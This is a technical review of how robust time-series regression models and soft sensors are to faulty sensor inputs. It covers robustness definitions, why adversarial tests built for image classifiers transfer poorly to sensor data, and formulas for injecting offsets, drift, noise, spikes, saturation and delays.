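# Robustness of time-series regression to perturbed sensor inputs

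## Regression on sensor signals and what robustness means

Time-series regression estimates a number from a sequence of measurements. Factories, power plants and vehicles use it when operators need a quantity that their sensors don't measure directly, such as the concentration of a product in a tank or the charge left in a battery. A model learns from past records that contain both the sensor readings and the correct value, then estimates that value from live readings, for which it is not yet known. Some live readings are wrong because probes age, cables work loose or a data logger repeats its last value for an hour. Robustness concerns how far the model's estimate is from the correct value when this happens.

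### Three examples

Mould makes penicillin in large stirred tanks, and measuring the penicillin concentration requires a laboratory test. *Modern day monitoring and control challenges* (Goldrick, Duran-Villalobos and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulator built from the batch records of a 100,000-litre fermentation. It provides readings of temperature, acidity, dissolved oxygen and waste gas composition every 12 minutes. The penicillin concentration is sampled only every 12 hours, and each result takes another four hours to arrive. A soft sensor, also called a virtual sensor, is a model that can fill such gaps by estimating a hard-to-measure quantity from readings that are easy to take. *A Soft Sensor Method with Uncertainty-Awareness and Self-Explanation* (2025) starts from 22 such readings in the same simulator.

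No sensor directly measures a battery's state of charge, the share of its capacity still available. *MuViS* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026), a collection of virtual-sensing tasks, includes the task of inferring it from current, voltage and temperature, plus four signals computed from those three. Each of the seven signals covers 12 seconds at ten samples a second, so the model predicts one number from 840 input values.

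The last example is a predictor of remaining useful life, the time or number of cycles left before a machine fails or needs service. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, used data from simulated jet engines, with 26 values at each time step. They dropped the values that hardly vary, kept 17, and trained a neural network to predict the remaining life from 30 steps. Nobody can check such a prediction until the engine fails.

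### What goes into the model

All three models take input in the same form. A *channel* is the stream of readings from one sensor. A *window* is the block of consecutive readings, from all channels, that the model receives as one input, arranged as a table with T time steps and C channels. The sampling rate, the number of readings per unit of time, determines how much time a window covers and therefore how a given fault appears in it. If a thermometer sticks at one value for a minute, its channel can be constant throughout a 12-second battery window, but the same fault corrupts at most one reading in the fermenter.

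Channels come in different units, so engineers standardize each one by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In an invented example, a battery window contains voltage and temperature readings taken once a minute and leaves out the current. In the training data, the voltage had a mean of 3.70 V and a standard deviation of 0.20 V, and the temperature had a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C.

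| Minute | Voltage (V) | Temperature (°C) | Voltage, standardized | Temperature, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.70 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.68 | 25.5 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3.66 | 26.0 | −0.2 | 1.2 |

Suppose a simple model predicts charge as 65, plus 10 times the average standardized voltage, minus 4 times the average standardized temperature. It returns 65 − 1 − 4.4 = 59.6 percent. If the true charge is 60 percent, the error is −0.4 percentage points and the squared error is 0.16. The *mean squared error* is the average squared error over all test windows. Squaring gives large errors more weight. For example, errors of 1, 1 and 4 points have an average size of 2 but a mean squared error of 6.

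The means and standard deviations come from the training data alone and stay fixed afterwards, as in the benchmark from *Quantifying Robustness* (Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues, 2025). A thermometer that reads 5 °C too high therefore always shifts the invented model's input by one unit. If the software re-centred every window on its own mean, a constant offset would vanish, but so would the true temperature level. If a controller holds the temperature so steady that its standard deviation in training was only 0.5 °C, the same 5 °C error becomes a shift of ten units, probably far outside anything in the training data.

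### Estimating now or forecasting later

A soft sensor estimates the current value of a quantity that none of its input sensors measures. In *MuViS*, Brandt and colleagues explicitly distinguish this from forecasting, since the output belongs to the moment at which the input window ends. A forecaster predicts future readings. In the experiments of Windmann and colleagues, for example, models received 90 past steps and predicted the next 30 steps of the same sensors.

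In forecasting, the inputs usually include the target's own past values, which are often the best predictor available. A soft sensor has no recent target value to use. Simple baselines reflect this difference. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) includes one that repeats the last recorded value or the last day's values. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026), which tests virtual sensors under faults, uses one that always predicts the average target value from the training data.

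Sensor faults also affect forecasters and soft sensors differently. If the target's own sensor is biased, a forecaster that relies on that channel can pass the bias into its prediction. A soft sensor has no such channel, so a fault reaches its output only through related quantities, but it also has no recent true value of the target to use when the measurements of those quantities are wrong. Much of the evidence on sensor faults comes from forecasting, and there is no good reason to assume that it applies unchanged to soft sensors.

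The labels are not always reliable, so it is better to classify a model by its inputs and outputs. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025) describes one penicillin model both as estimating the concentration and as forecasting it. Remaining useful life concerns the future, but a model that predicts it has no past measurements of it to use, which makes the model closer to a soft sensor.

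### A definition with two blanks

A *perturbation* is any change to the input window that leaves the true answer unchanged. When the change comes from the measuring chain (drift, a frozen reading, lost data), it is a *sensor fault*. Write X for the clean window, y for the true answer and f for the model. Two further things need a name. The *perturbation set* P(X) holds every altered window that the test has to consider. The *tolerance band* is the range around the true value, from y − τ to y + τ, within which a prediction counts as acceptable. The model is robust at X if

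|f(X′) − y| ≤ τ for every X′ in P(X).

In words: if the input moves within a stated set and the truth stays fixed, the error stays within a stated limit.

This is a special case of a more general account by Freiesleben and Grote (2023), who argue in *Beyond generalization* that calling something "robust" is incomplete on its own. A claim of robustness has to specify what should hold steady, what changes, which changes count, and how much movement is acceptable. In sensor regression, the prediction error should hold steady while the input window changes, but "robust" has no meaning until the other two are specified. If P(X) contains only the clean window, "robust" just means "accurate at X". If it contains every conceivable window, no model can pass unless the true answers all lie within 2τ of one another. With a wide enough tolerance band, every model passes.

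Whether the invented battery model counts as robust depends on the allowed error and the range of offsets. A temperature offset moves its estimate by 0.8 points per degree, so offsets of up to 5 °C either way give estimates from 55.6 to 63.6, against a true value of 60. The model is therefore robust at this window if the allowed error is ±5 points, but not if it is ±3. With offsets of up to 10 °C, it fails both limits.

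Real networks behave the same way. Pal and colleagues accepted estimates of a battery's charge within ±5 points of the true value and tried to prove, for 100 windows, that no disturbance of a given size could push the estimate outside that range. When the disturbance was confined to one of the five input channels, they succeeded for all 100 windows, even at 10 percent of the mean. When all five channels varied at once, at the last time step only, the proof succeeded for every window at 1 percent but for none at 2.5 percent. A failed proof doesn't show that the estimate can leave the accepted range, because the method overestimates how far the output can move. Calling this network robust tells a plant engineer very little without specifying the size of the disturbance and which channels and time steps it affects.

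Published benchmarks specify the perturbations they test, but the sizes differ. The largest constant offset is three standard deviations of the channel in *Reliable Virtual Sensing* and 0.75 standard deviations in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*.

Some authors limit the change in the prediction, |f(X′) − f(X)|, instead of its error. The error under a perturbation is at most the clean error plus this change. Limiting the error is better for a user, because a prediction can stay stable under perturbation and still be wrong.

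### Four things that robustness is not

Accuracy is the first property that can be confused with robustness. A method that always returns the training average is unaffected by sensor faults because it ignores the sensors, and it is useless for the same reason. An inaccurate model can also seem more sensitive to noise than it is. For the jet engines, Pal and colleagues accepted predictions within ±10 of the true remaining life. With noise on one channel at the last step, only 13 of 100 windows passed at each of the three noise levels. They remark that the network followed the true remaining life poorly to begin with. Most of the 87 failures are therefore probably due to ordinary inaccuracy and are weak evidence about the effect of noise.

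Generalization to new operating conditions is also a separate matter. The same study trained its battery network on data recorded at 25 °C and tested it on data recorded at −10 °C. The thermometer readings at −10 °C are correct, but the battery behaves differently in the cold, and a model that fails there has not learned that behavior. Freiesleben and Grote use "robustness" broadly enough to cover such changed conditions, which is reasonable in everyday speech. The distinction is useful in testing because an engineer can add a sensor fault to a recorded window and keep the recorded answer, whereas a changed process needs a new answer that the record does not contain. Windmann and colleagues left process changes out of their forecasting benchmark where scoring them would require a detailed plant simulator to supply the missing answers.

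Work on contaminated training data deals with sensor faults that occur before the model is trained. If a pH probe drifted through half of the training batches, the model may have learned a false relation and will then make errors even on accurate live readings. A robustness test perturbs only the inputs that a trained model receives. The two topics overlap when engineers deliberately add faults to the training data to make the model more robust.

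Finally, anomaly detection is a different task from regression. *Latent Variable Models in the Era of Industrial Big Data* (2022) treats soft sensing as regression, whereas fault detection judges whether the process is in an abnormal state. For example, a chemical-plant monitor in *OperAItor* (2026) takes 34 process measurements and the outputs of eight controllers, compares them with 3,040 samples from normal operation, and confirms a fault when a measure of abnormality exceeds its threshold for three samples in a row. It raises an alarm but does not estimate a concentration. A plant can therefore have an excellent alarm and a fragile soft sensor, or a soft sensor that may stay within its band during a fault that nobody notices.

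### A temperature reading rises by 5 degrees

The definition assumes that the true value stays fixed while the sensor reading changes. A tester can guarantee this for a recorded window, but often nobody can for a live one.

All three temperature readings in the invented battery window could rise by 5 °C because the sensor drifted or because the battery warmed. If the sensor drifted, the true charge is still 60 percent and the correct output is unchanged. If the battery warmed, the same voltages correspond to a different charge, say 56 percent. The model returns 55.6 percent in both cases, which is 0.4 points too low for the warm battery and 4.4 points too low for the drifted sensor. A model that ignored temperature and returned 60 percent would be correct for the drifted sensor but 4 points too high for the warm battery.

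Training cannot remove the conflict. The two situations produce the same window, and a model returns one number per window, but the right answers are 4 points apart, so the model must be wrong by at least 2 points in one of the situations. In general, the larger of the two errors is at least half the distance between the right answers. If both situations belong to the operating domain, the documented range of conditions in which the model is meant to work, no model whose only input is the window can keep its errors within a narrower band. Beyond this point, making a model less sensitive to temperature faults also makes it less sensitive to real changes in temperature.

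Other channels can sometimes show whether a changed reading reflects a real change or a sensor fault. If a fermenter warms, growth and waste gas should change too, so a jump in the temperature reading alone suggests a faulty thermometer. How much this helps depends on how much the channels overlap. Brandt and colleagues assume in *MuViS* that the kinds of sensor in a task are largely complementary, meaning that one cannot be reliably reconstructed from another. That is a good reason to install them all, but it also means that the others cannot fully replace one that goes wrong.

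Tracking signals over time only partly helps to distinguish sensor faults from real process changes. *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) monitors both the state of a process and how that state is changing. If the first measure stays in alarm while the second returns to normal, the process has moved to a new steady condition. But a faulty thermometer whose reading jumps by 5 degrees and stays there could well produce the same pattern. Plants also change set points, throughput and product grade on purpose, and *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) treats distinguishing such changes from failed sensors or fouled equipment as part of monitoring.

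Feedback control makes the problem worse because it can turn a sensor fault into a process change. In the simulator of Goldrick and colleagues, a controller regulates the fermenter's temperature through the cooling system. If the thermometer starts to read 5 degrees too high, the controller cools the tank until the reading is back at its set point, and by then the broth is 5 degrees too cold. The penicillin concentration may well change as a result, so the assumption of a fixed truth no longer holds. The remaining trace of the fault is in the cooling flow, which is a good reason to include controller outputs among the inputs, as the monitor in *OperAItor* does.

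The deciding evidence often lies outside the window of sensor readings, for example in a note that someone replaced the probe. In *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) use a language model to read maintenance records and shift logs and judge whether a soft sensor's current error comes from a biased or mis-scaled measurement, a change in load, a change in how fast the process responds, or a changed relation between readings and target. Their system then applies a limited correction to the soft sensor's output, or none when the evidence is thin. On a mineral-thickening process and simulated penicillin batches, it cut the mean absolute error by more than 20 percent in the main settings where conditions had shifted. It needs usable records and assumes that the dominant operating condition does not change often within one stretch of operation.

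## Why robustness tests for images do not carry over

Most robustness tests were designed for image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. With sensor data, it is hard to tell whether a temperature reading changed because the battery warmed or because the thermometer drifted. This problem hardly arises with photographs, because anyone can see that a noisy picture of a cat still shows a cat.

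Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, studied adversarial perturbations. An adversarial perturbation is the change, within a given set, that most increases a model's error. They changed every pixel value by a tiny amount, choosing the direction of each change to raise the error. An invisible change of this kind altered the class that GoogLeNet, an image network, assigned to a photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested ordinary damage instead. Their test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions such as fog, blur and noise, at five strengths each, to labelled photographs. Both approaches rely on assumptions that are reasonable for photographs but mostly wrong for sensor windows.

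### Checking that the right answer has not changed

*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) points out that a person can naturally check whether an image model was fooled by comparing the picture with the output. Hendrycks and Dietterich rely on the same ability when they argue that a classifier should cope with snow, blur and unfamiliar photo filters because people do. People can't check a soft sensor this way, because nobody can tell a battery's charge by looking at 840 numbers, with or without a fault in them.

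A robustness test assumes that the recorded answer is still correct after the input is perturbed. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, worked with tables of numbers, including simulated measurements from a ship's gas turbine, and let an attacker shift every normalized input by up to 0.1. They concede in a footnote that such a shift may change the true answer slightly, but assume for simplicity that it doesn't. This assumption is easier to defend for sensor faults, provided that the perturbation is one that a probe, cable or data logger could produce. A shift in an arbitrary direction might equally describe a slightly different turbine, for which the true answer could be different.

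Human perception also limits the size of image perturbations, since attackers usually want a change too small for anyone to notice. Sensor faults have no such limit. A thermometer that reads 40 °C too high is obvious on a chart, but the soft sensor keeps using its readings until somebody looks at the chart. The size of sensor perturbations should therefore be based on the errors the instrument can produce when it fails.

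### Failure without a label

A classifier fails when it returns the wrong class. To measure stability, Hendrycks and Dietterich also shift a photograph sideways one pixel at a time, or brighten it gradually, and count how often the predicted class changes between frames. This count is useless for regression. The invented battery model's estimate changes by 0.008 points when the thermometer reading changes by 0.01 °C, so almost every frame would count as a failure.

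A classifier computes a score for each class and reports the class with the highest score, so a perturbation can also change the scores without changing the reported class. If "cat" scores 8 and "dog" scores 2, a perturbation that moves each score by 2 still leaves "cat" with the highest score. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) notes that even the largest possible change in a classifier's scores may not change the class, whereas an attacker on a regression model maximizes the change in the output, and the user receives all of that change.

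There is therefore no agreed definition of a successful attack on a regression model. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) uses the input within a given distance that moves the output furthest. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) counts a perturbation as adversarial only if it moves the output by at least a threshold θ. Someone has to choose both θ and the width of the tolerance band, and the choice can only be based on how the prediction will be used. The direction of a regression error may also matter as much as its size. Overestimating a machine's remaining life by 40 cycles can leave it running when worn, while underestimating it by 40 leads to an early service.

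A separate difficulty is deciding how much the output should change. Nguyen and Raff argue that a small perturbation should not change a classifier's output at all, but should be expected to change a regression output somewhat, because different inputs normally have different target values. Penalizing every change during training would make the model's output vary less than the process it describes. They therefore penalize only changes larger than the gap between a training example's target and that of its nearest neighbour in the training data. This is sensible if the process really changed, but a sensor fault should not change the output at all.

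### One limit for unequal instruments

Goodfellow and colleagues justify their limit on pixel changes by the precision of the data. Digital images often store each pixel value in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to a smaller change. The same limit applies to every pixel because every pixel has the same format.

This argument is about measuring instruments, and it would carry over to sensors if each channel had its own limit. Standardization does not provide such limits, because it divides each channel by how much the measured process varied in the training data, which is unrelated to how accurate the instrument is.

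Suppose the voltmeter in the invented battery example is accurate to 0.005 V and the thermometer to 0.5 °C. The standard deviations were 0.20 V and 5 °C, and the model multiplies the average standardized voltage by 10 and the average standardized temperature by −4. An image-style test would allow every standardized reading to move by, say, 0.1.

| Limit on each reading | Voltage | Temperature | Largest effect of voltage | Largest effect of temperature |
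|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 0.02 V | 0.5 °C | 1.0 point | 0.4 points |
| Accuracy of the instrument | 0.005 V | 0.5 °C | 0.25 points | 0.4 points |

When the limits match the instruments, the thermometer matters more than the voltmeter, and the combined worst case is 0.65 points. Using the same limit for every sensor raises that figure to 1.4 points and makes voltage look like the main weakness, which might lead an engineer to pay for a better voltmeter.

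Published tests on sensor data mostly use the common limit anyway. Brandt and colleagues scale their faults by three standard deviations for every channel in nine datasets. They take this figure from a rule of thumb for spotting anomalies and leave open whether another scale would change the ranking of models. Their scale allows offsets of up to 15 °C in the battery example, but only 1.5 °C where a controller keeps the standard deviation at 0.5 °C. Windmann and colleagues, who test forecasters, state that they chose their limits for comparability across datasets and did not estimate them from how often faults occur in the field. A common scale is reasonable for comparing models but poor for predicting what will happen in a particular plant.

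### Distances between signals

A perturbation set usually contains everything within some distance of the clean window. Two distances dominate the image literature. If δ₁, …, δₙ are the changes to the individual readings, then

- the *L-infinity distance* is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|;
- the *L2 distance*, or Euclidean distance, is √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).

If each of 100 readings moves by 0.1, the L-infinity distance is 0.1 and the L2 distance is 1. If one reading moves by 1 and the others don't change, both distances are 1. An L2 limit of 1 allows a single spike of 1 but a constant offset of only 0.1, so the choice of distance affects how large each kind of fault can be.

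Both distances compare each reading with the reading at the same position, a method that was already questionable for images. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) explains that slightly rotating or shifting a photograph can produce a large distance, even though the change is almost invisible to people. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested how well people notice small changes in pictures and cautions against defining a small change by these distances or several more elaborate ones.

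For signals, the usual alternative is *dynamic time warping*, which may match a reading with an earlier or later reading in the other signal. The matching has to begin with the two first readings, end with the two last, never run backwards, and use every reading at least once. To find the cheapest matching between signals X and Z, a program fills in a table of costs:

C(i, j) = (Xᵢ − Zⱼ)² + the smallest of C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1) and C(i−1, j−1).

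The last entry is the sum of squared differences under the best matching, and its square root is the warping distance used here. Matching every reading with the one at the same position gives the L2 distance. In a study of classification, *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) prove that, for the same limit on distance from the original signal, the signals allowed under warping include all those allowed under L2, along with others.

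In another invented example, a tank's temperature peaks briefly, and a slow network delivers the readings one minute late.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True temperature (°C) | 20 | 20 | 30 | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| Delayed reading (°C) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 22 | 21 |
| Difference (°C) | 0 | 0 | −10 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The delay has an L-infinity distance of 10 and an L2 distance of √166, or 12.9. Warping matches each value to its delayed copy, and only the last pair, 20 and 21, differs, so the warping distance is 1. A thermometer that reads 5 °C too high throughout gives an L-infinity distance of 5, an L2 distance of 12.2 and a warping distance of 11.9. The two faults are therefore clearly separated by warping distance but barely distinguishable by L2 distance.

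To include a one-minute delay in an L-infinity set, a tester has to allow changes of 10 °C, which also lets in a 10 °C offset and a different error of up to 10 °C at every minute. A model that fails on such a set may well handle late data. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to pointwise distances in anomaly detection and proves a guarantee under warping instead.

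Warping is less suited to regression than its success in classification suggests, because the correct output often depends on timing. Two temperature peaks of the same height, one lasting ten minutes and the other twenty, can have a warping distance of almost zero, but the longer one may mean that a reaction released twice as much heat. A soft sensor that estimates the reaction's progress should respond to that difference. Belkhouja and colleagues acknowledge that the changes that should be harmless depend on what the model is supposed to recognize.

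The version that Belkhouja and colleagues use also has a problem with several channels, because it applies one matching to all of them at once. If the temperature arrives a minute late and the pressure arrives on time, no single matching can line up both, and the distance may be large again. A faulty connection to one instrument would cause this kind of delay. It is probably better to specify the delay directly, as one of the faults in the test, than to look for a distance that makes it small.

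### Order and cause

Sensor readings are ordered in time, unlike the pixels of a photograph, and the physical process links each reading to the ones before it. For example, a tank cannot cool by 20 degrees between two readings a second apart. A test that changes each reading independently ignores this link.

*Self-verifying time-resolved multicomponent gas analysis from raw sensor signals* (2026), which estimates gas concentrations, includes a perturbation that corrupts a recording without adding any false readings. It replaces the stretch from 70 to 90 seconds with the same stretch from the next recording, so only the two joins break the laws that govern the sensor's response. A check on the range of individual readings would not detect this. Another version cuts out a stretch and closes the gap, as an interruption in data collection might.

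The position of a fault in the window also matters, because a forecaster often depends most on the latest readings. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TS-Fault* that injecting faults at random positions would reduce a forecasting benchmark to a test of general noise sensitivity, so they place each fault where it is likely to do harm. They score a candidate stretch higher if it contains a change in the signal's behavior, lies near the peak or trough of a cycle, or fluctuates strongly, and if hiding it changes a reference model's forecast. This makes the test harder, but the results do not estimate average harm, because real probes do not fail only in such stretches. A soft sensor that averages a slow process over hours may also use old and new readings about equally, rather than depending most on recent ones.

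Sensor faults also persist across readings. A drifting probe is wrong in the same direction for hours, and a frozen one repeats the same value. Zhao and colleagues criticize earlier robustness studies for treating errors as independent from one reading to the next.

### The same size in different shapes

Take a linear model that multiplies n standardized readings from one channel by weights w₁, …, wₙ and adds the results. If the readings change by δ₁, …, δₙ, the output changes by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. What this amounts to depends on the pattern of the changes:

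- *Independent noise* with standard deviation s partly cancels out. The variances add up, so the output varies with standard deviation s√(w₁² + … + wₙ²).
- *A constant offset* b affects every reading equally and changes the output by b(w₁ + … + wₙ).
- *The worst perturbation* with no reading off by more than e adds e wherever the weight is positive and subtracts e wherever it is negative. The output changes by e(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

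One model averages the last 100 readings, so each weight is 0.01. Another subtracts the second-to-last reading from the last, as a model might do to estimate how fast a temperature is rising, so its weights are 1 and −1. The table also includes a drift that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over the 100 readings.

| Perturbation of size 1 | Effect on the average | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|
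| Independent noise (standard deviation of the output) | 0.1 | 1.41 |
| Constant offset | 1 | 0 |
| Steady drift from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Worst perturbation | 1 | 2 |

Which model is more robust depends on the shape of the perturbation as much as its size. Noise disturbs the difference 14 times as much as the average, but a constant offset shifts the average by its full amount and has no effect on the difference. An engineer who ran only the worst-case test would choose the average, because its result is 1 and the difference's is 2. That is the wrong choice if the plant's usual problem is a slowly drifting probe.

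The two worst cases also involve different patterns of error. For the average, the worst perturbation is a constant offset, so a badly calibrated probe can do as much harm as an attacker under the same limit. For the difference, the worst perturbation makes the last reading too high and the one before it too low. According to a 2008 lecture note from Stanford University, the worst input for a filter whose weights change sign swings between +1 and −1. Few broken thermometers behave like that, so the worst case for such a model may be a poor guide to the effect of sensor faults.

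Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, give the exact worst-case error of a linear model without a search. It equals the absolute error on the unperturbed input plus the perturbation limit times the sum of the absolute weights. If the limit is on the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared weights replaces that sum. In the battery example, the absolute values of the three temperature weights add up to 4. With a limit of one standard deviation, or 5 °C, on the temperature channel, the worst-case error is 0.4 + 4 = 4.4 points, the same error that the drifted thermometer caused.

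The formulas also help explain why adversarial perturbations have such large effects in images. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that the worst-case change in output grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even when the change to each input is limited. The effect of independent noise grows only with the square root of that number. If all weights have the same absolute value, the worst perturbation of n inputs therefore changes the output about √n times as much as noise of the same size. This factor is 388 for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 values, and 29 for a battery window of 840 values. A factor of 29 is still large, but results from images probably overstate how far the effect of an attack on a short sensor window can exceed that of ordinary noise.

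Neural networks are not linear, so the formulas describe them only for perturbations small enough that the network behaves almost linearly around the window. The effect of a perturbation still depends on its shape, however. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise added, then attacked them with perturbations of the same maximum size but in a more harmful pattern. Training with noise gave almost no protection. The networks misclassified 86.2 or 90.4 percent of the attacked images, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4 percent for a network without any defense. Training on adversarial perturbations reduced this to 17.9 percent.

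The virtual sensors tested by Brandt and colleagues differ in a similar way. For seven of the nine models, a channel stuck at one value raised the error most, relative to the error on clean data. For the other two, both trained to withstand certain faults, noise was worse.

### What image research does contribute

Sensor testing can still borrow from image testing, and the most useful idea to borrow is probably the graded test. Hendrycks and Dietterich apply each corruption at five strengths because noise or fog can be harmless when weak and ruinous when strong, and testing at one strength would miss the difference. Sensor benchmarks have adopted this idea as *severity*, a number from 0 to 1 that sets the strength of an injected fault. Brandt and colleagues step through 20 severities, and Windmann and colleagues draw them at random from the whole range. Zhao and colleagues explicitly follow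 the philosophy of ImageNet-C but adapt it to faults that unfold over time and across channels.

Image research also established that a model's error on corrupted inputs is a different measure from the accuracy it loses to corruption. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's comparison, AlexNet, an older network, misclassified 43.5 percent of clean photographs, and the newer ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9 percent, about 55 percent of AlexNet's error. On corrupted photographs, ResNet-50's error averaged about 77 percent of AlexNet's, so its relative advantage was smaller. After subtracting each network's clean error, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement from AlexNet to the newer networks. The newer networks' higher accuracy on clean photographs accounted for their better results on corrupted ones.

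This distinction also applies to regression with two small changes, neither of which requires class labels. Brandt and colleagues divide the error under faults by the clean error, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract it. Because sensor data has no standard baseline model like AlexNet, Brandt and colleagues use a predictor that always returns the training average as their fixed baseline.

Gradient search also transfers to regression. It uses the slope of the model's error with respect to each input to decide which way to push that input, and a squared error has a slope just as a classification loss does. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (Mode and Hoque, 2020) applied two such methods from image work to forecasts of a household's power consumption. A single step raised the error of three networks by 11 to 20 percent, and 200 small steps raised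 it by 22 to 26 percent. As in image tests, the same bound applied to all inputs, and the result did not have to resemble a fault. The experiment therefore shows that the forecasts are sensitive to small coordinated changes, but not how a failing meter would affect them. Testing that would require limiting the search to faults that a meter can actually have.

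## Sensor faults written as perturbations

A tester injects a fault by applying a formula to a recorded window. The formula's settings include the size of the error and the reading at which it begins. The example here is an invented temperature channel with a training mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 8 °C. Its true readings over six hours are 20, 22, 26, 30, 28 and 24 °C. The true reading at step t is xₜ, and the reading that reaches the model is x′ₜ.

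Papers can use the same fault name for different formulas. In *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* (2009), Balaban, Saxena and colleagues catalogued how eight types of sensor fail and noted that the field had no agreed terms, which is still true. Balaban and colleagues use "drift" for an error that changes over time, while Windmann and colleagues use it for a constant offset in SensorFault-Bench, their 2026 forecasting benchmark. A noise fault replaces the signal with random values in the 2009 paper, but adds random values to the signal in SensorFault-Bench.

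### Wrong values

| Fault | Formula for x′ₜ | Readings (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| None | xₜ | 20, 22, 26, 30, 28, 24 |
| Offset of 6 °C | xₜ + b | 26, 28, 32, 36, 34, 30 |
| Drift that reaches 6 °C | xₜ + b(t − 1)/(T − 1) | 20, 23.2, 28.4, 33.6, 32.8, 30 |
| Attenuation to a quarter, around the mean μ | μ + a(xₜ − μ) | 20, 20.5, 21.5, 22.5, 22, 21 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 8 °C (one random draw) | xₜ + eₜ | 24, 14, 28, 42, 24, 18 |
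| Spike of 60 °C | xₜ + h at one step | 20, 22, 86, 30, 28, 24 |
| Saturation at 26 °C | the smaller of xₜ and c | 20, 22, 26, 26, 26, 24 |

Offsets come from wrong calibration or a physical change at the sensor. For instance, when the bond between a thermocouple and a hot surface degrades, the thermocouple is cooler than the surface and reads too low. Ageing tends to produce drift. According to Balaban and colleagues, a resistance thermometer exposed to high temperatures can drift by several degrees a year. At 3 °C a year, the error changes by only 0.03 °C during the 96 hourly readings in a SensorFault-Bench window, so a constant offset approximates the drift well.

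In their tests of soft sensors, Brandt and colleagues also include errors that grow from zero to as much as three standard deviations by the end of the window. When a window lasts only seconds or minutes, such rapid growth looks more like a component failing than like ageing.

Faults can also begin or end inside a window. The formulas in *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home sensors, include a start τ and a duration Δ, and alter only the readings from τ until just before τ + Δ. If the 6 °C offset begins at the fourth reading, the channel becomes 20, 22, 26, 36, 34, 30. The temperature seems to jump by 10 °C in an hour, although the actual rise was 4 °C. A constant offset across the whole window does not affect a model that uses only the changes between readings, but an onset inside the window does. SensorFault-Bench applies each offset to the whole window, so it never tests the onset.

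Attenuation occurs when, for example, a piezoelectric crystal comes loose from the surface it is measuring and receives less of the stress. The physical formula is x′ₜ = a·xₜ, which shrinks readings towards zero. SensorFault-Bench scales the standardized readings instead, which shrinks them towards the training mean. With μ for the mean, σ for the standard deviation and z for the standardized true reading, a physical gain fault turns z into

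a·z + (a − 1)μ/σ.

The second term is an offset that SensorFault-Bench leaves out. It is zero for an accelerometer whose readings swing around zero. For the temperature channel with a = 0.25, it is −0.75 × 20/8, a downward shift of almost two standard deviations. The faulty readings are then 5, 5.5, 6.5, 7.5, 7 and 6 °C. Because a real gain fault in such a channel can act mostly like an offset, testers who want to reproduce one should apply it before standardization.

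Noise and spikes often have electrical causes. *Sensor Faults* (Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan, 2010) shows accelerometer readings that scatter more widely once the supply falls below 5 volts, and a humidity sensor that returns a single value about three times the neighbouring readings. Software can also cause spikes, for example by decoding an error code as a measurement. SensorFault-Bench adds one spike to each affected channel. Brandt and colleagues instead give each reading up to a 30 percent chance of a random error of up to three standard deviations.

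Saturation happens when the true value exceeds what the instrument can report. Brandt and colleagues use a hard version, as in the table, and a soft one that keeps 40 percent of the excess over the limit. Their limit narrows from three standard deviations to zero as severity rises, so at full severity the hard version returns the training mean at every step.

Real faults don't always match one formula. Attarha and Förster, in *Sensing the Unknowns* (2024), overheated a carbon dioxide sensor, used a humidity and temperature sensor that had aged, and let soil build up on another. They recorded the damaged sensors alongside healthy ones and found that several faults could be present at once. They recommend combining offset, gain and noise:

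x′ₜ = β + α·xₜ + eₜ.

Their evidence comes from a handful of sensors, some damaged on purpose, but the physical reasoning applies more widely, since contamination or ageing can change both the offset and the gain. With an offset of β = 2 °C, a gain of α = 0.9 and no noise, the example channel reads 20, 21.8, 25.4, 29, 27.2 and 23.6 °C. The offset and gain errors largely cancel, so no reading is off by more than 1 °C, whereas the offset alone would make every reading wrong by 2 °C. With other values of β and α, the two errors could just as easily reinforce each other.

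### Right values at the wrong time

A delay of d steps gives x′ₜ = xₜ₋d. Common causes in industrial data collection include slow networks, late log entries and unsynchronized clocks. If the reading before the window was 19 °C, a one-hour delay produces 19, 20, 22, 26, 30, 28. When the delay affects only this channel, the model pairs the latest pressure reading with a temperature of 28 °C, although the tank has already cooled to 24 °C. Each channel looks normal by itself because the misalignment is only between channels.

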